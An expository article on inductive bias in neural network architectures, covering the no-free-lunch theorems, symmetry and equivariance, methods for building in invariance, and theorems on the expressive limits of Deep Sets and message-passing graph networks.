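# Inductive bias and neural network architecture: what built-in structure does for learning and generalisation

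## Inductive bias, symmetry and how an architecture carries them

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. A machine learning program receives examples, such as labelled photographs or molecules with measured energies, and has to produce a function that generalises, meaning that it also works on inputs outside the examples.

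A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs match the examples. The architecture stays fixed during training and determines which operations the network applies, what connects to what, and which connections use the same weight. Designers can build assumptions about the problem into the architecture, and a common one is symmetry. For example, the total price of a shopping basket does not depend on the order of the items, and the energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces. A network with a symmetry built in does not have to learn it, but training cannot remove it where the assumption is false. People who build networks disagree about how often building in symmetry is worthwhile once data and computing power are plentiful.

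### Why data alone never settle a prediction

Tom Mitchell's 1980 Rutgers University technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, gave the classic argument that a learner needs inductive bias to generalise. A learner with no preferences keeps every function that agrees with its training examples and answers a question about a new input by taking a vote among them. For any input outside the training set, each remaining function is paired with another that gives the opposite answer on that input and matches it everywhere else. Both fit the training data equally well, so the vote always ties. An unbiased learner can therefore only look up the examples it has already seen.

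*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways of sorting the kinds into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, four of the 256 sortings are still possible, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. Whatever method a learner uses to pick one of the four, its predictions for the untried kinds will be entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. Its average error on them is therefore one half, the same as random guessing.

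The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this result. Averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation is the routine practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that does best on it, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that does worst. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that each beats the other on equally many targets.

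The result depends almost entirely on the equal weighting, so it doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice. Under that weighting, the labels of the six tried bowls carry no information about the other two, which is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. Real problems are not like this. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of image and table datasets to far below the size that random labels would need. The narrower conclusion that any procedure going from data alone to predictions must contain a bias still holds.

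Whether an inductive bias helps depends on the problems it is applied to. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a sum over all possible target functions, where each term is the weight the algorithm gives a function multiplied by that function's weight in the real world. This sum determines how well the algorithm generalises. Building a symmetry into an architecture gives more weight to functions with that symmetry, which helps on problems that have it.

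### Hard and soft bias, and where a bias sits

A hard bias excludes functions from the model. A soft bias leaves them in and only makes some of them less likely to be learned. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curve fitting. Allowing only polynomials of low degree is a hard bias. The soft version allows a high degree $J$ but charges more for each higher power, minimising

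$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If the points lie on a straight line, the cheapest good fit is the line. If they do not, the curve is free to bend.

An architecture's expressive capacity is the set of functions it can represent for some choice of weights. A hard bias shrinks this set, and more data cannot restore the functions it removes. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this risk early for programs that learned concepts in a fixed descriptive language, where the wrong language could make a concept impossible to state and therefore impossible to learn. A soft bias does not carry this risk, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on language models and linguistics, argues that soft constraints matter more than hard limits in large networks.

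Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) separates the bias that comes from choosing a class of models from the implicit bias of the optimiser, the procedure that searches for good weights. A model with two weights is enough to show the second kind. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a single training example that has input $(1,1)$ and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here means changing both by the same amount. Starting from $(0,0)$ it arrives at $(1,1)$, and starting from $(3,0)$ it arrives at $(2.5,-0.5)$. At the new input $(1,0)$, the first run predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. The architecture and data are the same in both runs, but the predictions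 differ because gradient descent reaches a different perfect fit from each starting point.

Initialisation can bias large networks too. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already favour simple sequences over complicated ones. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists other sources of bias, including weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), the order in which the examples arrive, and data augmentation (training on transformed copies of the examples). Augmentation counts as a bias even though it acts through the data, because the copies come from the designer's belief about the problem, not from measurement.

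Swapping one architecture for another changes both the functions the network can represent and the route the optimiser takes through them. A gap in test error between two networks is therefore not enough to determine which change produced it.

### Symmetry groups, invariance and equivariance

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Doing one after another gives a third member of the set, doing nothing is a member, and every member has an inverse. (Mathematicians also require that the bracketing of a chain of transformations makes no difference.)

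The permutations, or reorderings, of $n$ items form such a group. It has $n!$ members, which is 24 for four items and 3,628,800 for ten. The rotations of three-dimensional space form another, an infinite group made up of the $3\times3$ matrices $R$ with $R^{\mathsf T}R = I$ and determinant 1.

To apply a transformation $g$ to a list of numbers, write it as a matrix $\rho(g)$. For a permutation, $\rho(g)$ shuffles the entries. For a rotation acting on a position in space, it is $R$ itself. A function $f$ is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output alone:

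$$f(\rho(g)\,x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

It is equivariant if the output transforms in step with the input:

$$f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)\,x) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$ is the identity for every $g$. The average of a list is invariant under permutations, while the list of each entry's distance from the average is equivariant, since shuffling the entries shuffles the distances in the same way. Under rotations, a molecule's energy is invariant and the forces on its atoms are equivariant, since they rotate with the molecule.

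A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, as *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both equivariant, then $f_2(f_1(gx)) = f_2(g f_1(x)) = g f_2(f_1(x))$. A designer can therefore check each layer separately, stack as many as needed, and finish with an invariant step such as a sum if the output should be a single number.

Ordinary layers are not equivariant to rotations. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A half-turn sends $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, and ReLU sends that to $(0,0)$. Applying ReLU first leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged, and the half-turn then gives $(-1,-1)$. The results differ, so ReLU on raw coordinates is not equivariant.

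A designer builds a symmetry into an architecture through weight sharing, which means using the same parameters at several places in the input. For example, a linear layer $y = Wx$ that maps $n$ numbers to $n$ numbers has $n^2$ free weights. If the layer must be equivariant under every permutation, the weight from entry $j$ to entry $i$ can depend only on whether $i = j$. All the diagonal weights are then equal, and so are all the off-diagonal weights, which leaves two free parameters for any $n$. Similarly, a linear map from one three-dimensional spatial vector to another has nine weights, but rotation equivariance leaves only one, a factor that scales the vector and reverses it if negative.

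If a network is exactly equivariant, a transformation that leaves its input unchanged must also leave its output unchanged. For example, a permutation-equivariant network given the list $(3,3,5)$ must produce identical outputs for the two 3s, even if the task is to tell them apart.

An unconstrained model is a network without the symmetry under discussion, though it may have others. For example, a network with no rotational symmetry can still give the same output whatever order a molecule's atoms are listed in.

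### Counting the yes/no functions of four bits

A small example shows how a symmetry narrows the choice of functions. Four bits can take $2^4 = 16$ values. A yes/no function assigns one of two answers to each value, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such functions. Suppose the answer may not depend on the order of the bits. Then 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 must all get the same answer, and in general only the number of ones matters. That number is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are only five answers to choose, which leaves $2^5 = 32$ functions.

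Restricting a learner to the 32 functions lowers its sample complexity, the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. The restricted learner can identify the function from five well-chosen examples, one for each number of ones. Random examples take longer, because 0000 and 1111 are rare. Without the restriction, 2,048 of the 65,536 functions still fit the same five examples, and by Mitchell's argument half of them output 0 and half output 1 on each of the remaining 11 inputs.

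Order-blindness limits expressive capacity. The 32 functions include "at least three ones" and "an odd number of ones", but not "the first bit is a one". The best an order-blind function can do on that last task is to guess yes when most of the bits are ones, which is right for 11 of the 16 inputs. More training examples cannot remove the other five errors.

How many functions a symmetry rules out depends on the group. If the output only has to stay the same under cyclic shifts, which move the bits along and wrap the last one round to the front, the 16 four-bit inputs fall into six classes and 64 functions remain. With four bits, this is almost as restrictive as requiring the output to stay the same under any reordering. With twenty bits, the 1,048,576 inputs fall into 52,488 classes under shifts but only 21 under reordering. Assuming that order doesn't matter is therefore much stronger than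 assuming that position doesn't matter, and it does more harm when it is wrong.

Real problems have too many inputs to count in this way, so researchers measure how error falls as the training set grows. The error often follows a power law, error $\approx c\,n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. The same form is used for growth in parameters or compute. With $\alpha = 1/2$, halving the error takes four times the data, and with $\alpha = 1$ it takes twice the data. A built-in symmetry that lowers $c$ reduces the data needed for a given error by a constant factor, while one that raises $\alpha$ reduces it by a factor that grows with the training set.

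### What the common layers build in

A fully connected layer joins every input to every output with a separate weight. A stack of such layers, called a multilayer perceptron, has almost no built-in structure. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of computing the centre of mass of $n$ planets. The order in which the planets are listed does not affect the answer, but a multilayer perceptron treats the $n!$ orderings as different inputs and, in the worst case, has to learn each one separately.

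A convolution slides one small filter across an image or a sequence. This builds in locality, meaning that each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood, and weight sharing, meaning that the same filter is used at every position. If the input shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. By the definitions above, this makes the layer translation equivariant, although Battaglia and colleagues call the property translation invariance. Invariance comes only when a later step pools over all positions. Image borders and downsampling make the equivariance approximate.

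A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. It applies the same $f$ at every step, so the update rule does not depend on $t$. The order of the inputs still matters a great deal, and the state must preserve information from early inputs through every later update.

Message passing works on a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each node $i$ collects a message from each of its neighbours and adds them up:

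$$f_i' = \sum_{j \in \mathcal N(i)} h(f_i, f_j, e_{ij}),$$

where $f_i$ describes the node, $e_{ij}$ the edge, and $h$ is a small network shared by all edges. A sum ignores order, so renumbering the nodes merely renumbers the outputs. The wiring between nodes arrives with the input, which lets one network handle graphs of many shapes. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) treats a set as a graph without edges and a grid as another special case. For nodes with positions in space, using only the differences $x_i - x_j$ adds indifference to translation. Rotation takes more work.

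Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that attention, the core operation of the transformer architecture, is message passing in which every node is a neighbour of every other. Each node $i$ compares its learned "query" vector with the learned "key" vector of each node $j$ to compute positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ of the nodes' "value" vectors. Without position information, attention is exactly permutation-equivariant, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same three output vectors in a different order.

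Attention on its own ignores word order, and the usual remedy is to encode each element's index in its vector, so that "dog" in first place and "dog" in third place are different inputs. Attention still treats the pairs of word and position symmetrically, but the network can now distinguish different orderings of the same words. Many language models also block attention to later words, which breaks the symmetry in a second way. Lippmann and Hamprecht's statement that transformers "enforce exact permutation equivariance" is therefore true of attention without position information or masking, but not of a language model reading a sentence.

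### Ways to obtain a symmetry

The most direct way to give a network a symmetry is to build it into the wiring, but there are several others. To compare them, take $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and suppose the order of the two inputs should not matter. It currently does, because $f(2,5) = 11$ and $f(5,2) = 17$.

The architectural solution is to force the two weights to be equal. For larger sets, *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, Deep Sets, which applies one network $\phi$ to every element, adds the results and passes the total to a second network: $\rho\left(\sum_s \phi(s)\right)$. Theorems describe which functions this form can represent. There are more options for rotations, and each has a drawback. The network can take in only distances and angles, but then its layers cannot pass directions to one another. Group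 convolutions keep a separate copy of the features for each rotation in a finite set, so the computation grows with the size of the set, and three-dimensional space has few suitable finite sets. Tensor field networks store internal quantities that rotate like arrows or more complex geometric objects. They handle all rotations exactly, but they need special multiplication rules, and the computation for a naive implementation grows with the sixth power of the level of angular detail. A later reformulation reduced this to the third power.

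Averaging over transformations means running an unmodified network on every transformed copy of the input and averaging the outputs. In the example, both orders give $(11+17)/2 = 14$. The symmetry is exact, but ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, each requiring a run, and rotations give infinitely many copies. Practical versions average over a small set of transformations computed from the input.

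Canonicalisation turns each input into a standard pose before the network receives it. For the two numbers, sorting them so that the larger comes first means the answer is always 17. For a molecule, a small auxiliary network or a geometric rule picks an orientation, and the main network works in that frame. If the output is a direction, a final step rotates it back. A large practical advantage is that any ordinary network can serve as the main one. The method is weak on inputs that are nearly symmetric. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe an almost perfect sphere with a tiny dent that determines its orientation. If the dent moves a little way round, the sphere hardly changes, but the standard pose turns with the dent and the prediction may change abruptly.

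Data augmentation trains the network on both $(2,5)$ and $(5,2)$ with the same target. It works with any network and any symmetry group. The bias is soft because the network learns the symmetry only approximately, and the symmetry may not hold on inputs far from the training data.

A symmetry penalty puts the failure of equivariance into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \lambda\,\big\|f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) - \rho_{\text{out}}(g)f(x)\big\|^2,$$

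averaged over training inputs and sampled transformations $g$. For $f$ at $(2,5)$ the penalty term is $(17-11)^2 = 36$, and it vanishes when the two weights agree. The penalty can also act on the weights directly. Wilson sketches a soft convolution built this way: start from a fully connected network, then charge for every weight that a convolution would lack and for every difference between weights that a convolution would share. The strength $\lambda$ is a dial. At zero the model is unconstrained, and as $\lambda$ grows the soft bias hardens towards the exact symmetry, so the designer can leave room for data that obey the rule only roughly.

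## Theorems on what permutation-invariant networks can represent

A network with permutation invariance built in cannot represent any function that depends on order, and it may also be unable to represent some functions that don't. A family of networks is universal if, with a suitable choice of size and weights, it can approximate every continuous function with the symmetry as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. (A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly.) Networks for sets are universal when they are wide enough, and theorems give the necessary width almost exactly. The standard networks for graphs are not universal at any width.

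### A linear layer with two free weights

A short calculation shows why a permutation-equivariant linear layer $y = Wx$ has only two free weights. Let $P$ be the matrix of a permutation $\pi$. Equivariance requires $WP = PW$, or entry by entry

$$W_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = W_{ij},$$

so a weight keeps its value when the permutation moves both of its indices. Some permutation sends 1 to 5 and 2 to 3, so $W_{12} = W_{53}$. The same reasoning works for any two off-diagonal weights, and for any two diagonal ones. No permutation turns a diagonal position into an off-diagonal one, because $\pi(i) = \pi(j)$ only when $i = j$. Two free values therefore remain, and the layer has the form

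$$W = \lambda I + \gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}, \qquad y_i = \lambda x_i + \gamma \sum_j x_j,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a standard layer on a set is permutation-equivariant exactly when its weights have this form. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = -1/n$, for example, gives each entry's distance from the average.

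For 100 elements the layer has 2 weights, while an unconstrained layer has 10,000. If each element is a vector of 64 features, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ become $64 \times 64$ matrices, and the layer has 8,192 weights, while an unconstrained layer has 40,960,000. Since $n$ does not affect the number of weights, the same layer can process a set of five elements or five thousand.

A linear function with a single permutation-invariant output must weight all its inputs equally, so it can only return a multiple of their sum. It therefore gives $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ the same output. Any further expressive power has to come from nonlinear steps before and after the sum.

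### Encoding, adding and decoding

Zaheer and colleagues introduced the Deep Sets design, $\rho\left(\sum_{x} \phi(x)\right)$. The encoder $\phi$ turns each element into a code (a list of numbers), and the decoder $\rho$ turns the sum of the codes into the answer.

A pair of numbers shows why this form loses nothing except the order. Let the encoder be $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, and suppose that the total for two unknown numbers $a$ and $b$ is $(5, 17)$. Since $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, it follows that $25 = 17 + 2ab$, so $ab = 4$. Two numbers with sum 5 and product 4 are the solutions of $t^2 - 5t + 4 = 0$, which are 1 and 4. The decoder can therefore recover both elements and compute any order-blind function of them. For the larger of the two, with $p_1$ the sum and $p_2$ the sum of squares, the decoder is

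$$\rho(p_1, p_2) = \frac{p_1 + \sqrt{2p_2 - p_1^2}}{2} = \frac{5 + 3}{2} = 4.$$

Recovering three numbers also requires the sum of their cubes. If the sum, the sum of squares and the sum of cubes are 7, 21 and 73, the pairwise products add up to $(7^2 - 21)/2 = 14$, and the product of all three numbers is $(7^3 - 3\cdot 7\cdot 21 + 2 \cdot 73)/6 = 8$. The numbers are therefore the solutions of $t^3 - 7t^2 + 14t - 8 = 0$, which are 1, 2 and 4. For any number of elements, the Newton-Girard formulas convert the sums of powers into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the elements.

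Zaheer and colleagues used this argument to prove that every continuous permutation-invariant function of $M$ numbers between 0 and 1 has the Deep Sets form, with a continuous encoder and decoder. The decoder is continuous because the roots of a polynomial shift only slightly when its coefficients do. The encoder is the same for every target function, so only the decoder has to change between tasks. Large enough ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, so they can approximate both the encoder and the decoder.

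### How wide the code must be for sets of numbers

The width of the code is how many numbers each element contributes to the sum. Zaheer and colleagues also proved that a width of one is enough when the elements come from a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their encoder turns item $c$ into $4^{-c}$. The set containing items 1 and 3 has the total $1/4 + 1/64$, or 0.101 in base 4, whose digits show which items are present. Every value a computer can store belongs to such a list, so width would seem not to matter.

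This code is useless in practice. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues proved in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) that for some functions an encoder of width one has to be discontinuous at every rational number, and a neural network cannot compute such an encoder. Their follow-up, *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021), illustrates the problem with greyscale images of $256 \times 256$ pixels, of which there are $2^{2^{19}}$. Even if the meaningful images are numbered first, some of them have enormous positions. Adding the image at position $2^{2^{16}}$ to a set changes the total by one part in $4^{2^{2^{16}}}$, which no hardware can register.

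When the encoder and decoder must be continuous, the minimum width for sets of $M$ numbers is exactly $M$. The code of Zaheer and colleagues has width $M+1$ because it sums each power of the elements from 0 to $M$. The zeroth powers always sum to $M$, and Wagstaff and colleagues showed that the code works without them. They also proved that width $M$ is enough for sets of any size up to $M$. The power code needs a correction in this case because, with $M=2$, the sets $\{3\}$ and $\{3,0\}$ both give the totals 3 and 9. Replacing every missing element with a placeholder value outside the allowed range fixes this.

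The proof that a smaller width is not enough uses the maximum. Suppose a continuous encoder and decoder compute the maximum of $M$ numbers exactly, and two sets have the same total code. The decoder must then give both sets the same maximum. Replace that maximum in each set with the same number, chosen to be smaller than every element of either set. Both total codes change by the same amount, so they still agree, and the new maxima must agree too. These are the second-largest elements of the original sets. Repeating the step shows that the two sets are identical.

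A code that yields the exact maximum must therefore preserve the whole set. Any continuous map from sets of $M$ freely varying numbers to fewer than $M$ numbers gives two different sets the same code, so the width must be at least $M$. Not every function needs this much width, and the sum, for example, needs a width of only one.

Approximating the maximum takes a much narrower code than computing it exactly. With $\phi(x) = e^{ax}$ and $\rho(s) = (\log s)/a$, a code of width one gives an answer that is too high by at most $(\log M)/a$. For $\{1,4\}$ and $a = 1$ it gives 4.05, and increasing $a$ brings the answer as close to the true maximum as desired. The result about exact computation therefore left open whether a narrow code could approximate every function.

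Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2021 that it cannot. Their counterexample is a function that sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them. For two numbers between $-1$ and 1, this is the gap between them, apart from a constant. If the code has width one, the pair $\{1,-1\}$ has the code $\phi(1) + \phi(-1)$ and a gap of 2. As $z$ moves from $-1$ to 1, $\phi(z)$ moves continuously from $\phi(-1)$ to $\phi(1)$, so for some $z$ it equals their average. The pair $\{z,z\}$ then has the same code as $\{1,-1\}$, but its gap is 0. The decoder must give both pairs the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 1 on one of them, which is no better than always answering 1.

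For larger sets, the proof uses the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, a result in topology about continuous functions in many dimensions, in place of the step with $z$. At width $M-1$, the worst-case error on this function is again no lower than that of a constant function. The average error over typical inputs could still be small, because this result concerns only the worst case. The difficulty comes from summing codes, since a network that sorts the numbers first can compute the same function with a single weighted sum.

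PointNet, a network for point clouds (sets of points in space), takes the largest value in each position of the code instead of the sum. Kimura and colleagues show that it otherwise has the same form as Deep Sets. It also needs width $M$, since with a narrower code it cannot represent the sum of the elements. If the code has fewer positions than the set has elements, at least one element does not supply the largest value in any position. Replacing that element with a copy of one that supplies a largest value leaves the code unchanged but changes the sum.

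### Sets of vectors, and encoders that see several elements

In most applications the elements are vectors, such as the three coordinates of a point. Encoding each coordinate separately isn't enough to distinguish sets of vectors. The sets $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$ have the same sums and sums of squares in each coordinate, because these sums don't depend on how the coordinates are paired. Including the sum of the products $xy$ separates the sets, since it is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

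Including all such products up to degree $N$ gives a code of width $\binom{N+D}{D} - 1$ for $N$ vectors of $D$ numbers each. Tabaghi and Wang (2023), in *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors*, proved that this width is enough for a continuous encoder and decoder. The width is 5 for two points in the plane, but 176,850 for 100 points in three-dimensional space.

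Tabaghi and Wang also claim that a width of $2DN$ is enough, which is 600 for 100 points in space. Their idea is to use a continuous function to label each distinct element of a set with its own number. The code combines every coordinate with the label, so the decoder can tell which coordinates belong together. One such function works for all vectors with rational entries, and they extend the result to other vectors by continuity. The claim depends on this last step, because a continuous function on the rational points does not always extend continuously to the points between them.

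Other results from the same period depend on the kind of encoder. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) reduced an earlier exponential bound on width to a polynomial one. The earlier bound applied to encoders built from complex analytic functions, which are very smooth, and the improvement came from allowing encoders that are only continuous. For one such encoder, which applies a linear layer and then takes powers, the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives a minimum width between $N(D+1)$ and $N^5D^2$. For 100 points in three-dimensional space ($N=100$, $D=3$), that is between 400 and 90 billion.

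Until recently, the best lower bound for vectors was the one for single numbers, which does not grow with the vectors' dimension. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proves that Deep Sets needs a width of at least $d(n-1)$ for $n$ vectors of dimension $d$. It cites work by Dym and Gortler showing that $2nd+1$ is enough, so the necessary width is now known to within a factor of about two.

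The lower bound is easy to prove if one encoder must work for every target function. The encoder must then map different sets to different codes, and since a set contains $nd$ free numbers, the width must be at least $nd$. The proof is harder when the encoder can be chosen to suit the target. For this case, Sved and colleagues construct a target that is 0 on one collection of inputs and 1 on another. Every encoder that is too narrow maps some input from the first collection to the same code as some input from the second, so the error is at least one half.

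An encoder can also process several elements at once. In Janossy pooling, which Murphy and colleagues proposed in 2018, the network encodes every ordered group of $k$ elements and adds up the results. Deep Sets is the case $k = 1$, and attention resembles $k = 2$ because it compares elements in pairs. Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate the benefit of larger groups with recipes. If the encoder processes one ingredient at a time, the decoder has to work out from the total that garlic clashes with vanilla. An encoder that processes pairs can detect the clash directly.

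| Elements of the set | Encoder takes in | Width at least | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | one element | 100 | 100 |
| 100 vectors of 3 numbers | one element | 297 | 601 |
| 100 vectors of 3 numbers | two elements | 9 | 601 |
| 100 vectors of 3 numbers | all 100 | 1 | 1 |

The 9 in the table is Sved and colleagues' lower bound for $k = 2$, which grows roughly as the square root of $d(n-2)$. The true requirement for pairs could be anywhere between 9 and 601. In the last row, the encoder sees the whole set and can compute the answer itself, but the exact sum then has $100!$ terms, one for each ordering, compared with about 10,000 for pairs and 100 for single elements.

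### Message passing and the Weisfeiler-Leman test

Each layer of a message-passing network updates each node's state using its previous state and the sum of its neighbours' messages. The network then adds up the final states of all the nodes to produce a single output for the graph.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for checking whether two graphs differ, works in almost the same way:

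1. Give every node the same colour, or a colour for its type if the nodes have types.
2. For each node, list its own colour and the colours of its neighbours, keeping repeats but ignoring order.
3. Assign new colours, so that two nodes match exactly when their lists match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the grouping of nodes stops changing, then compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have.

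If the counts differ, the graphs are different. If they match, the test has not settled the question.

A path of five nodes and a graph made of a triangle and a separate edge both have two nodes with one neighbour and three with two. After one round, both graphs therefore have two "blue" nodes and three "red" ones. In the second round, each red node in the triangle has two red neighbours, but on the path only the middle node does. The colour counts now differ, so the test distinguishes the graphs.

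The test cannot distinguish a hexagon from a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, each with exactly two neighbours. All the nodes start with the same colour, and because every node always has two neighbours of that colour, both graphs end with six nodes of a single colour.

A message-passing network cannot distinguish the same pair, for the same reason. If every node starts in the same state, every node receives the same sum and updates to the same new state, so the final total over six nodes is identical for the two graphs. No choice of weights or depth lets the network detect whether a graph contains a triangle or is connected.

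Two nodes with the same colour after a given number of rounds also have the same state after that many layers, because the colours record everything that each layer takes in. A message-passing network therefore cannot separate any pair of graphs that the test cannot, however deep or wide it is. Xu and colleagues established this limit in 2018 and showed that a network can reach it. To match the test, each layer must give different results for different collections of neighbours, so the theory of codes for sets carries over to graphs, as Tabaghi and Wang note.

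Suppose no atom has more than nine neighbours, and the encoder gives carbon the code 1, hydrogen 10 and oxygen 100. If the network sums the neighbours' codes, a total of 12 can only mean two carbons and one hydrogen. Averaging would lose this information, since one carbon and one hydrogen have the same average as two of each. Taking the maximum would lose it too, because it ignores repeats. One number is enough here because there are only a few types of atom. If each neighbour carries $d$ continuously varying numbers, a continuous code needs a width of at least $md$ to distinguish all collections of $m$ neighbours.

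The limit also affects real molecules. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share an edge, while bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula $\mathrm{C_{10}H_{18}}$. In each, two carbons have three carbon neighbours, four are next to one of those two, and the other four are one step further away. The colours match in every round, so a message-passing network that receives only the atoms and bonds must predict the same value of any property for both compounds.

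### Higher-order networks and random node labels

One way to overcome the limit is to give states, or colours, to pairs of nodes. Each pair starts with one of three colours, depending on whether it is a node paired with itself, two neighbours, or two different nodes with no edge between them. The update for $(u,v)$ records the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together for every node $w$. After one round, neighbours in a triangle have a different colour from neighbours in a hexagon, because only those in the triangle have a neighbour in common.

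Larger groups of nodes give stronger tests. Tabaghi and Wang credit Morris and colleagues (2019) and Maron and colleagues with showing that higher-order networks match these higher-order tests.

The computation grows quickly with group size. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, ordinary message passing sends 6,000 messages per layer. Keeping a state for each pair of nodes takes a million states, and updating each one involves 1,000 other nodes, which makes a billion steps per layer. Groups of three would need a billion states. For any fixed group size, the corresponding test still cannot tell some different graphs apart.

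Maron and colleagues worked out which linear layers on a graph's table of connections are permutation-equivariant. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the table has $n^2$ entries, so an unconstrained layer from one table to another has $n^4$ weights, or 100 million for $n = 100$. Under permutation equivariance, the weight from entry $(k,l)$ to entry $(i,j)$ can depend only on which of the four indices are equal. There are 15 ways to divide four indices into groups of equal ones, so the layer has 15 free weights for a graph of any size. By the same reasoning, the layer for sets has two weights, because its two indices are either equal or different.

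Wagstaff and colleagues point out that for nonlinear functions, by contrast, the necessary width of Deep Sets grows with the size of the set. Networks built from such linear layers become universal if their internal tables have enough dimensions, but Tabaghi and Wang estimate that these tables need on the order of $N^N$ entries for $N$ nodes, which is ten billion for ten nodes.

Random node labels overcome the limit with much less computation. If every node in the hexagon and the triangles starts with a different random number, the first layer can record each node's neighbours by number. The second layer can then check whether two of those neighbours are also neighbours of each other, which happens only in the triangles. Tabaghi and Wang prove more generally that if the nodes carry distinct labels, two nested sums, one over each node's connections and one over the nodes, are enough to represent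 any permutation-invariant function of the graph. The theorem does not guarantee that the decoder is continuous, so a neural network may not be able to approximate it.

The price of random labels is that the output depends on the draw, so the network is invariant only on average. Murphy and colleagues used a similar method for sets: feed the elements in random order to an order-sensitive network and average the outputs of $p$ runs. If the output has variance $\sigma^2$ over all $M!$ orders, Wagstaff and colleagues give the variance of the average as

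$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\cdot\frac{M!-p}{M!-1}.$$

It reaches zero only when $p$ covers every order, although Murphy and colleagues obtained good results even with $p = 1$. A network with random labels also has to learn from its training data that the labels are meaningless, so it loses some of the data efficiency that a built-in symmetry is supposed to provide.

The extra capacity can improve accuracy only if the data contain graphs that the simpler network confuses and that need different answers. Information about the nodes makes such cases less common. For example, if one carbon in the hexagon and one in the triangles are replaced by nitrogen, the colour test separates the two graphs in the second round, because the nitrogen's neighbours are connected to each other in the triangle but not in the hexagon. If a dataset contains few or no confusable pairs, the more expressive network gains little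 or nothing from separating them, and its additional freedom can make it fit noise. A network that can separate more graphs therefore does not necessarily have a lower test error.

### Existence of weights and success in training

The negative results in this section hold for every choice of weights, so no training method can overcome them. The positive results only show that suitable weights exist. Wagstaff and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that the encoder and decoder in their theorem "can be successfully learned", and that a code wider than $M$ may train better.

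The functions in the proofs are often impractical to use in a real network. With 100 numbers between 0 and 1, the power code includes the sum of hundredth powers, to which an element of 0.5 contributes about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic loses that contribution if the set also contains a 1. The narrow code for the maximum can instead produce numbers that are too large. To guarantee an error below 0.01 for 100 numbers, $a$ has to be about 460, and $e^{460}$ is roughly $10^{200}$, far beyond the largest number that the 32-bit format common in machine learning can store.

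Even when two designs can represent the same functions, one may be easier to train. A wide enough Deep Sets network can represent any interaction between elements, but its encoder processes each element separately, so the decoder has to learn all interactions from the sum of the encodings. Murphy and colleagues suspected that this makes the network harder to train on tasks that depend heavily on relationships between elements.

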